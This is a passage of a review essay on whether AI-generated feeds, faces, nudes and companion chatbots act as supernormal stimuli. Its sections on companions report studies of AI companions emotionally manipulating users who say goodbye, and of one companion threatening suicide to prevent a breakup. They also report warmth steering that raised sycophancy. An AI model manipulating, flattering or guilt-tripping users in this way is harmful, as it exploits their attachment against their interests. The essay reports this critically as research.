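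The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users said they wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the platform. People used the ranked feed more but valued its posts barely more, which resembles the gap between wanting and liking, although the two results come from different studies.

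Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten posts each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility. But most of the hostility it removed was aimed at the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common, and posts by opponents became rarer. Asking people what they want does not seem to remove an evolved preference for their own group. The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, and nobody used the resulting feed.

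*Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension that gives people more control by letting them re-rank their feeds according to values they choose. Participants often gave higher priority to knowledge (72.3 per cent), usefulness (56.8 per cent) and wisdom (54.5 per cent). These choices show the preferences people would like to have, but someone who asks for more wisdom may still spend time on gossip.

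In a field experiment with 9,386 Americans, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Participants received either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. None of the five ranked posts by users' stated preferences.

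Across the five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell very slightly, wellbeing did not change, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. If the usual ranking depended on a uniquely powerful cue, people would probably have lost interest when other posts replaced some of its choices, but they hardly did. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most of the alternatives kept many posts the platform had selected, so the experiment removed only part of the original ranking.

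Both studies compared one feed with another. Neither tested whether a ranked feed draws a stronger response than its natural counterpart, which is probably news and gossip from people one knows.

### Feeds of generated video

A feed that generates its own content could go further, since it would not have to wait for somebody to film the ideal clip. It could make many versions, measure how long people watched each and base the next batch on those watched longest, much as Ponce and colleagues did with pictures. This requires viewers' reactions to influence what the generator makes. If users ask for clips and the platform only ranks them, the loop is the same as on any other video app.

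Two large companies launched such feeds in 2025. Meta introduced Vibes. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) presented it as a test of whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. On 30 September, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing generated videos, which it announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI's page now lists the app as unavailable from 26 April 2026, less than seven months after its release.

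Sora's closure is weak evidence about the appeal of its videos. OpenAI shut it down because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), and that can happen whether or not a service is popular. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. Because TikTok was an established video app, his experience is better evidence of the pull of a ranked feed than of any added effect of generating the clips.

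Streaming allows a rough comparison of generated and human music, because both appear in the same catalogue. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. If generated music were generally a supernormal stimulus, we would expect more listeners to seek it out.

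The comparison is uneven because Deezer labels generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners are less likely to come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of familiar songs, and most new human recordings probably attract few listeners too. But the share of streams overstates how many people were listening. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that proportion still held in 2026, genuine streams of these tracks could have been as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on the service.

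## Generated faces and sexual images

Generated faces are easier to test than generated music or video feeds because researchers can show people a generated face and a photograph under the same conditions and ask the same question about both. Some experiments test whether people mistake a generated face for a photograph, and others test whether they find it more attractive than a photographed one. These are separate qualities, since a realistic face can be plain and people can admire an obvious drawing. Neither kind of experiment shows that anyone would choose the picture over a real person.

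### Cues in attractive faces

Research on facial attractiveness focuses on averageness, symmetry and sex-typical features. Averageness is how close a face's proportions are to the mean for its population. A computer blend of many faces is usually more attractive than most of the faces in it. Sex-typical features differ between men and women, such as fuller lips and a smaller jaw in women.

Researchers disagree about why people like these features. One view is that the features once indicated health or fertility, so people who preferred them left more children. However, studies have found only weak and inconsistent links between facial attractiveness and measured health. Another view is that the brain processes typical examples of any category easily, and people enjoy that ease. People also prefer average-looking dogs, birds and wristwatches, which supports this view. If this view is right,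 averageness may not be a cue in the relevant sense, because it may never have been associated with anything useful.

Averageness also has a natural limit, the average face itself, whereas sex-typical features can be exaggerated much further. In 1994 the psychologist David Perrett and his colleagues blended the women's faces that raters liked best, and people preferred the result to a blend of all the faces. They liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated how it differed from the overall blend. This is what peak shift or an open-ended preference would predict, at least over the modest range the team tested.

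Psychologists often describe averageness with a model called face-space, in which each face is a point, each dimension is a way faces differ, and the average face is at the centre. Faces near the centre are easily confused with their neighbours, while distinctive faces lie further out and are easier to remember. A program trained on many photographs tends to reproduce their most common properties, so its faces may lie closer to the centre than real faces do.

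### Faces that pass for photographs

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reported in *AI Hyperrealism* that participants judged 66 per cent of generated faces to be human, but only 51 per cent of photographs. The participants were 124 White Americans, and all the faces were White. The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator that is now several years old, and had already been screened for obvious flaws.

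The effect appeared only for White faces. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with the same generator, people judged generated White faces to be human in 69.5 per cent of cases and photographs of White people to be human in 52.2 per cent. For faces of other groups, the figures were 50.5 and 51.3 per cent. About 69 per cent of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White, which may have made its White faces especially typical.

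In a second experiment, 610 people who did not know that any of the faces were artificial each rated them on one of 14 qualities. They found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive than the photographs, and less memorable. The generated faces passed for human mainly because they seemed well proportioned, familiar and unremarkable. Attractiveness does not explain it, since people judged attractive faces human less often when the other qualities were held constant.

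In *Too good to be true* (2026), the psychologist James Dunn and his colleagues tested whether people who are unusually good at recognising faces are also better at spotting generated ones. They compared 36 "super-recognisers", who had top scores on standard face-recognition tests, with 89 motivated people of somewhat above-average ability. Everyone saw 100 photographs of White people and 100 generated faces matched for gender, posture and expression. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that the super-recognisers were correct 57.3 per cent of the time and the others 50.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

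Dunn's team also measured the faces with neural networks trained to recognise identities. The generated faces were closer to the centre of the networks' face-space than the real ones, meaning they were more average. Averageness usually makes a face more appealing, but super-recognisers were more likely to call a face artificial if it was near the centre. The other participants did not use this clue.

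The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) attributes the results to "the most advanced face-generation systems", but the faces may not have been new. The test used the same number and kind of faces as Miller's. According to the abstract, super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15 per cent. If that means percentage points, the typical sample was right about 42 per cent of the time. Miller's participants were right about 43 per cent of the time, recognising 34 per cent of the generated faces and 51 per cent of the photographs.

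*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) provides better evidence about a newer kind of generator, which builds a picture by gradually removing random noise. The researchers compared 400 photographs with 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, which is of the newer kind. Software located 478 points on each face, and the researchers measured how far these were from the average real face of the same gender and race. Both sets of generated faces were more average than the photographs, by about half a standard deviation, and the two generators did not reliably differ.

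On average, the generated faces were 11 to 13 per cent closer to the average real face. As a rough illustration, if faces varied independently on ten features, about 2 per cent of real faces would be within one standard deviation of the average on all ten. If generated faces varied 12 per cent less on every feature, about 5 per cent would be within that same range on all ten. Very average faces would then be more than twice as common among generated faces as among real ones, but they would still occur among real people. The most average of Ivory and Nightingale's 1,200 faces was a photograph of a real man.

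Their results also cast doubt on the idea that averageness makes a generated face look real. Within each combination of source, gender and race, people judged more average faces no more or less accurately. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that measured averageness may differ from perceived averageness, or that super-recognisers may notice something else and mistake it for averageness.

Newer models do not necessarily generate more realistic faces. Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, describes research in which people rated a newer model's faces the most trustworthy, but less realistic than an older model's.

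### Are generated faces more attractive?

Few studies directly compare the attractiveness of generated and photographed faces, and they do not all measure the same thing. The broadest is *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), which covers 27 image generators. Both human raters and automated scoring programs generally rated the generated faces as more attractive than the photographed ones. The programs scored 23 per cent of the generated faces above the median professional fashion model.

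That is a high share, since very few people look like fashion models. But half of the models score above the median by definition, so the typical generated face was less attractive than the typical model. These generators mostly produce faces within the human range, and advertising has surrounded people with faces from the top of that range for generations.

*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also reports higher attractiveness ratings for generated faces. Participants could distinguish them from photographs at better than chance, so the faces did not need to pass as real to be appealing. Participants also remembered the generated faces better, whereas Miller's participants had rated such faces less memorable. Perhaps people are bad at predicting what they will remember, or the faces used in the two studies differed.

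The largest gap comes from a narrow comparison between generated smiles and those of real patients after orthodontic treatment. In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes*, dentists, dental students and laypeople rated the generated smiles 78.8 out of 100 on average and the real ones 37.9. Straight, even teeth are a plausible cue to health, and software can draw them perfectly. But patients who have just finished treatment don't necessarily have the best natural smiles, so the study does not show that generated smiles exceed the natural range.

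People may also rate a generated picture highly because of its image quality rather than the face it shows. Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, compared professional photographs with AI-generated headshots of the same people. The 817 American adults in the study rated the generated headshots higher in quality, but did not rate the people in them as significantly more socially attractive or trustworthy. Social attractiveness is not the same as sexual appeal, but the result suggests that people can prefer an image without preferring the face in it.

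*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) removes the effect of image quality in another way. Participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all generated, although half were photographs of celebrities. By comparing only the photographs, the researchers could test whether people ranked a face higher because it was attractive, without differences in rendering affecting the result. If raters reward attractive faces when they mean to reward good pictures, developers who use those ratings to improve a generator will also make its faces more attractive, whether or not they intend to.

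### Attractiveness and belief

Attractiveness may also influence whether people believe that a face is real. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues showed 145 people photographs of 109 real faces for half a second each and asked how attractive each face was. They then falsely told the participants that about half of the pictures were AI-generated, and showed all the pictures again. On average, participants judged 44 per cent of the faces to be fake.

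The researchers separately analysed faces of the sex that each participant was attracted to. Men were more likely to believe a face was real the more attractive they had found it. Women were more likely to believe a face was real if they had found it either attractive or unattractive than if they had rated it in between. Both effects were small, and attractiveness explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's judgements of whether faces were real.

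The men's result seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, whose participants judged attractive faces human less often. But half of Miller's faces were generated, and the generated ones were more attractive on average, so attractiveness was a useful clue that a face was artificial. Makowski's faces were all real, so attractiveness could not help participants identify artificial ones. Makowski and colleagues think that faces that provoke a stronger reaction also feel more real. Neither experiment tested whether people would rather look at, or meet, someone they believed was real.

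Sexual arousal may also depend on whether people believe a picture is real. Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024), in *Real is the new sexy*, used 60 photographs of models in underwear or swimwear and told 57 heterosexual men and women that some were AI-generated, though none were. The more real a picture seemed to participants, the more arousing they rated it. Believing that a picture was real could have increased their arousal, or they could have taken their arousal as a sign that it was real.

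A second experiment tested the direction of the effect. The researchers showed the photographs to 108 people, labelling half as the work of professional photographers and half as AI-generated, and swapped the labels between participants. They report that the AI label reduced arousal by 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The article's table of averages instead shows higher arousal for the AI-labelled pictures, presumably because its rows are mislabelled. The finding needs replication because of this discrepancy and the small sample.

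*Anti-AI Bias Toward Couple Images and Couple Counseling* (Döring and Mohseni, 2025) reports a weaker effect from a larger experiment with milder pictures. Döring and Mohseni showed the same romantic images of couples to a national sample of 2,658 German adults. People who believed that AI had made the images rated them 0.21 standard deviations lower. Döring and Mohseni also reviewed 15 earlier publications that used this method for art, music, health advice and news. Eleven found a bias against content labelled as AI-made, two found a bias in its favour and two found no consistent effect. Of the 15, only Marini's used sexualised images.

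These results set people apart from the birds in Tinbergen's experiments. A gull sits on a large plaster egg because of its size and shape, but a person's response to an image depends partly on believing that it shows a real person. Marini and colleagues suggest that real people are more arousing because an intimate connection with them is possible, at least in principle. They add that pictures believed to be artificial still arouse people, just as characters in novels still move readers.

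A label can have this effect only if viewers see it and believe it. Without one, a good generated picture may get as strong a response as a photograph. Long and colleagues varied both the origin of their headshots and the label, and found that viewers perceived generated headshots as higher in quality, but that disclosure lowered perceived quality. The same design could be applied to sexual images to show whether the label cancels any advantage the generated picture has.

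### Generated nudes and exaggerated bodies

Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026) compared generated nudes with real ones in *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*. They asked 604 men and 45 women in the Czech Republic, all attracted to women, to rate 30 pictures of naked female figures one at a time. The pictures were of six kinds: photographs of women with natural-looking bodies, photographs of women whose breasts, hips and lips appeared surgically enlarged, AI-generated women, older-style computer graphics, silicone dolls, and hentai, a Japanese style of pornographic cartoon with greatly exaggerated features.

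Participants rated the AI-generated nude women the most sexually attractive, ahead of the photographs of natural-looking women. They also found the generated images more pleasant to look at, rating them about 4.0 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.5 for the photographs. But they rated the photographs as more realistic, which is the opposite of what one would expect if realism were the main source of the generated images' appeal.

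The study's design favoured the generated pictures. The researchers generated three versions of each figure and kept the best, and three of their five prompts asked for an attractive face. They chose the photographs for their resemblance to a set of computer-generated models, not for their attractiveness. Some prompts asked for a smile, while most figures in the other groups had neutral expressions. In a fairer test, one panel would pick the most attractive pictures from equally large pools of photographs and generated images, and a second panel would rate them. Many participants came from a volunteer register for research on sexuality, so they may not be typical.

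The women with surgically exaggerated bodies were rated least attractive on average, although their score did not differ reliably from the cartoons'. Their pictures also averaged only about 2.2 out of 5 for pleasantness. Hilton's comparison of enlarged breasts to the paper wings that attract male butterflies would predict higher ratings. The exaggeration may have gone past the peak of the response, as peak shift would allow. But the pictures also differed in pose, lips and footwear, so it is impossible to tell from them which feature put people off.

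Average ratings can also hide a strong attraction in some people. The cartoons scored poorly overall, but younger participants liked them more than older participants did. Zakreski and colleagues note that "hentai" has been the most common search term on Pornhub since 2021. People who search for it are not a random sample, so a survey average is weak evidence of what they would choose.

This matters for generated pornography because users can make it to order. PsyPost's *AI-generated pornography opens new doors and raises new questions* describes websites where people customise images, videos and artificial characters to suit their fantasies. Suppose that an image loses 10 points of appeal for each feature that is one standard deviation from the viewer's ideal, and that the loss grows with the square of the distance. If ideals vary between people by one standard deviation, the best single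 image for everybody loses an average of 10 points per feature, or 30 points across three features. An image made to match one viewer's ideals loses none for that viewer. A customised picture could therefore appeal to that viewer more than any photograph without exaggerating anything. Experiments that show everyone the same pictures cannot detect this advantage.

### Waist-to-hip ratio

The human study closest to Tinbergen's method concerns the waist-to-hip ratio, which is waist size divided by hip size. In many studies, men have preferred women's figures with a ratio of about 0.7, and some researchers think a low ratio indicates youth and fertility. In *Waist-to-Hip Ratio as Supernormal Stimuli* (2019), Farid Pazhoohi and his colleagues examined the ratio as it appears to a viewer, which varies with angle and pose.

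Pazhoohi and colleagues used a computer model of a woman standing either straight or in contrapposto, the pose of many classical statues, with her weight on one leg and her hips tilted. The tilt makes the waist-to-hip ratio look lower on one side. They turned the model through eight angles and tracked the eyes of 25 heterosexual men and 43 heterosexual women. Participants found the contrapposto pose more attractive, and they looked first, more often and for longer at the side where the ratio appeared lower. The researchers concluded that apparent ratios below the usual optimum act as supernormal stimuli.

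As in the experiments with model gull heads, the experimenters changed one cue while keeping the figure the same, and they measured a response without asking viewers to report it. But a living woman can also stand in contrapposto, so the most effective version was within the natural range. Most of the viewers were heterosexual women, whose eye movements are hard to interpret as a mating response. Turning or tilting a body also changes more than the apparent waist. Looking is a weak measure of attraction, since people also stare at what surprises them. A stronger experiment would lower the waist-to-hip ratio in steps, well past what a human body can reach, to find the point at which desire begins to fall.

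### Generated images and the four-part test

Generated faces and nudes contain cues that people plausibly evolved to respond to. This is most plausible for sex-typical features and signs of youth and health. It is less plausible for averageness, the feature that most clearly distinguishes generated faces from real ones, because people may like average faces only as a side effect of how the brain recognises things.

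Several studies report a stronger response to generated pictures than to photographs. This doesn't meet the second part of the test, because the natural object is a real person, and these studies, like those of conventional pornography, never compared a picture with one. They show at most that generators readily produce pictures more attractive than ordinary photographs, and that careful selection can increase the difference.

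No experiment described here let people choose between a generated image and a real person, or even gave them free access to both generated and conventional pornography and let them choose. When Zakreski and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, 60 per cent of the participants who had watched pornography had never come across any made by AI, and only 4 per cent came across it often, compared with 76 per cent for pornography showing real people. Those figures are old and mostly reflect what was available. A better test would give regular users equal access to both kinds for several weeks, with and without labels, and record what they watched and whether they spent less time with a partner or looking for one.

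A generated image, like conventional pornography, cannot provide a partner or a child. A generated character that also talks, remembers and seems to return the user's interest could compete with a partner in ways that an image alone cannot.

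## Social cues in AI companions and the response to increasing warmth

An AI companion answers its user, so it can present social cues that a picture cannot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year and 4 per cent did so every day. Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products built for companionship.

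### Five social cues

Descriptions of AI companions mention five cues again and again. Each plausibly tells people something about one another:

| Cue | What it may signal between people | How a chatbot can exaggerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | A friend puts you ahead of other demands | Instant replies at any hour |
| Attention | A friend cares enough to notice and remember | A response to every detail of every message |
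| Affirmation | A friend will take your side | Agreement and reassurance nearly every time |
| Self-disclosure | A friend trusts you with a secret | Invented confidences from the first day |
| Apparent need | A friend would find you hard to replace | Statements that it misses the user or cannot cope alone |

Between people, these cues are informative partly because they require some sacrifice. A friend who listens to you all evening cannot spend that evening with anyone else, and a friend who tells you a secret risks your passing it on. A chatbot's replies require no such sacrifice, and the same software can respond to millions of users at once. Its cues can be stronger than any friend could sustain, but they don't indicate that someone will support you when you are ill.

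Software cannot exaggerate all five cues equally. A chatbot can at most be constantly available, but it can express need in ever stronger terms.

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults said they became more invested in an AI partner because it was always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. Only availability is clearly a cue, since the other two reasons describe drawbacks that the AI partner lacks.

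### "Hyper attachment"

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, explains the appeal of companions through attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe infants' ties to their caregivers. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* lists the four markers of attachment that he uses:

- Proximity maintenance: wanting to stay physically or psychologically close to someone.
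- Separation distress: feeling upset when that person is lost or unavailable.
- Safe haven: turning to them for comfort under stress.
- Secure base: drawing enough security from them to go out and explore the world.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. In one study of 14 users of Replika, a popular companion app, people made the chatbot part of daily routines such as lunch or bedtime. In another, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships.

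He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access, steady affirmation, personalised replies and little risk of rejection. People can also become attached to celebrities and treasured objects, but these do not reply. Companions also seem to have feelings, so users may feel responsible for looking after them. On this account, companions engage evolved responses for both seeking and giving care.

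"Hyper" describes what the product offers, but the second part of the four-part test requires a stronger response from users. The closeness ratings come nearest to measuring that response, but even these Replika users rated themselves closer to a family member than to the chatbot. People who keep using a companion app are also likely to be those who bonded with it, and some may have few close relationships to compare it with. The 12-study review mentioned earlier does not settle whether such bonds are true attachment.

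De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot is not harmful in itself but becomes dysfunctional when the companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt software update. In that case the harm comes from suddenly losing a cue, and a companion that stayed as warm as before would do less damage.

### Controlling warmth with a steering vector

To test the effect of stronger social cues, researchers have to vary the cues while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Kirk and colleagues did this with relationship-seeking AI, a model that acts as if it wants a bond with the user. In its relationship-seeking replies, the model expressed personality, humour and emotion, claimed to have life experiences, disclosed more over time and showed interest in the relationship.

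A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, and added it to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download. If h is the original list and v is the steering vector, the model continues from

h + λv

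where the researchers choose λ. A positive λ makes replies more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes them colder and more formal, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

They found v by training on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

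The researchers steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When a simulated user asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ and the replies remained coherent.

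The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but participants with a warmer model probably also had a more agreeable one. The trials therefore tested a combination of cues and cannot show which of them people responded to.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

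The main trial recruited 2,028 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five levels of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), about 400 to each. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

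Averaged over the month, the two relationship-seeking levels differed from the two relationship-avoiding levels as follows, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be due to chance) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations would see only the early advantage.

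Each week, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. By contrast, this rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and by more with warmer models, mainly because of an increase in the final week. Perceived understanding, which covered feeling connected and understood, fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking. Their evidence is suggestive, but sadness at an ending is an indirect measure of wanting. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, and 93 per cent said they enjoyed the study, so some may have been sorry that the study itself was over. That regret would not explain why warmer models produced more distress. A larger gap is that participants talked to the model because the study required it, and the researchers did not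 measure how often they would have returned unprompted.

Two other outcomes come closer to measuring wanting. People who spent a month with relationship-seeking models reported a stronger intention to seek AI company in future, whereas a single session had no reliable effect on that intention a month later. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest, so overall the warm and cold groups did not reliably differ.

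The researchers also tracked each person's ratings. For 23 per cent of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate was one extra person for every 11 when they compared warm models and emotional topics with cold models and political topics. The classification depended on the direction of the two trends, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in distress could be enough to include someone.

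Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection showed no benefit from warmth. Users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and the margins of error make a difference much above 0.1 unlikely on either measure. Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics.

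Extra warmth did not make the trial's conversations more beneficial. The trial does not show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot instead of seeing people, because its health results come from comparing one chatbot with another, and five to ten minutes a day would leave most people ample time for friends.

### Why moderate warmth was most appealing

Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). The most relationship-seeking model (λ = 1) was less engaging and produced less attachment. The intention to seek AI company and the tendency to see the model as a friend also peaked at the moderate level.

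A simple open-ended preference for warmth predicts a continuing rise, so the result is evidence against such a preference over this range. A preference with a peak fits the result better, whether it comes from peak shift or an inborn optimum. The researchers tested only two positive levels, so the true peak could be well below or above 0.5.

A third possibility is that people like warmth without limit but dislike insincerity. The most relationship-seeking model displayed stronger emotion and claimed experiences that no software has had. Kirk and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that warmth puts people off when it exceeds what they expect of a machine, and compare the result to the "uncanny valley", the unease people may feel at a robot that looks almost human.

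A peak in appeal at moderate warmth does not show whether people prefer moderate warmth or would like more but find a very warm chatbot hard to believe. In an invented example, a warmth level of λ adds 10λ points of appeal, with no upper limit, and disbelief subtracts 10λ². Total appeal is zero at λ = 0, peaks at 2.5 when λ = 0.5 and is zero again at λ = 1. If the chatbot could be equally warm without saying anything unbelievable, its appeal at λ = 1 would be 10.

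An experiment could test whether appeal drops at high warmth because of the warmth itself or because of the AI's false claims to feelings and a personal history. Researchers could raise attentiveness and affirmation in steps while removing all such claims. If appeal still peaked, people would seem to have a limit for warmth itself. If it kept rising, the false claims were probably the problem. Researchers could also leave the claims in and send the same replies under a human name, which would make the claims of life experience believable.

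Perceived understanding fell fastest over time with the warmest models, as one would expect if people gradually found the warmth hollow. But if the warmth seemed hollow because the model did not know them, memory should have helped. Participants clearly noticed when their model remembered earlier conversations, yet memory had no reliable effect on how engaging or likeable they found it. Boredom with a repetitive style could explain the decline for warm models, but not why ratings of cold models rose.

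An average curve can also hide differences between people. If some prefer a formal assistant and others want as much affection as possible, the average may peak in between even though few people like the middle level best. Each participant experienced only one level of warmth, so the trial could not show how any one person's response changed as warmth increased. A companion app that adjusts to each user could identify those who want more warmth.

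These results do not establish a supernormal response, because the trials did not measure the warmth of human friends on the same scale. If a good friend's messages would score about 0.2, a peak at 0.5 is an exaggeration of human warmth, but if they would score 0.5, people prefer a chatbot that is as warm as a friend. Researchers could find out fairly easily by asking participants to rate messages from real friends on that scale.

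### The trend towards relationship-seeking models

General-purpose models have been moving towards the peak. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at about λ = 0.28.

In a separate test, raising λ by one unit raised the score by 2.39 points. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the trend is equivalent to λ rising by about 0.4 units a year, which would take the median model from 0.28 to 0.5 in roughly seven months.

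Future changes in warmth could show what is driving the trend. If developers are training on users' ratings, warmth should level off near the point users like best, but if it is a side effect of something else, such as making models sound more human, it could keep increasing past that point. Companies sometimes reverse course. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because of concerns that the model had become too flattering, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025).

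### Replies to goodbyes

Companion apps can also use social cues to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 11.5 per cent of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 23.2 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. They did so more often in longer conversations.

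The team then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. They used GPT-4o to write the user's side for four exchanges, sent a goodbye and classified the app's reply. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Across the other five apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59 per cent, followed by Talkie (57), Replika (31), Character.ai (26.5) and Chai (13.5).

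The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion said it would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted that it had more to say, described physically holding the user back or, in a few cases, ignored the goodbye.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same manipulative messages or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

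| Reply to the goodbye | Further chat (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea of need | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic prolonged the conversation, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. That tactic, a hint, worked by arousing curiosity. In a replication with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points but left enjoyment unchanged, so people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy the conversation more. The effect was about the same whether they had been talking for 5 or 15 minutes.

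Jessie's plea of need, a claim to exist solely for the user, is the clearest example of an exaggerated social cue. Of the five tactics, it kept people for the shortest time, and it made them far more inclined to quit the app. Some participants mocked it. This is evidence against the idea that stronger expressions of need are better at keeping people, at least after 15 minutes with a companion. A plea might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

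Ordinary manners explain part of the extra use. The researchers examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of these conversations and answered politely in 43 per cent. Unlike a friendly farewell, which closes a conversation, a question or an unfinished remark invites an answer. People would probably also wait if a friend had one more thing to say, but the experiment had no human comparison.

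*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examines longer relationships through interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews show that such behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

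### California's SB 243

California was among the places that responded with legislation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*.

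Companies that offer such chatbots in California have several duties:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
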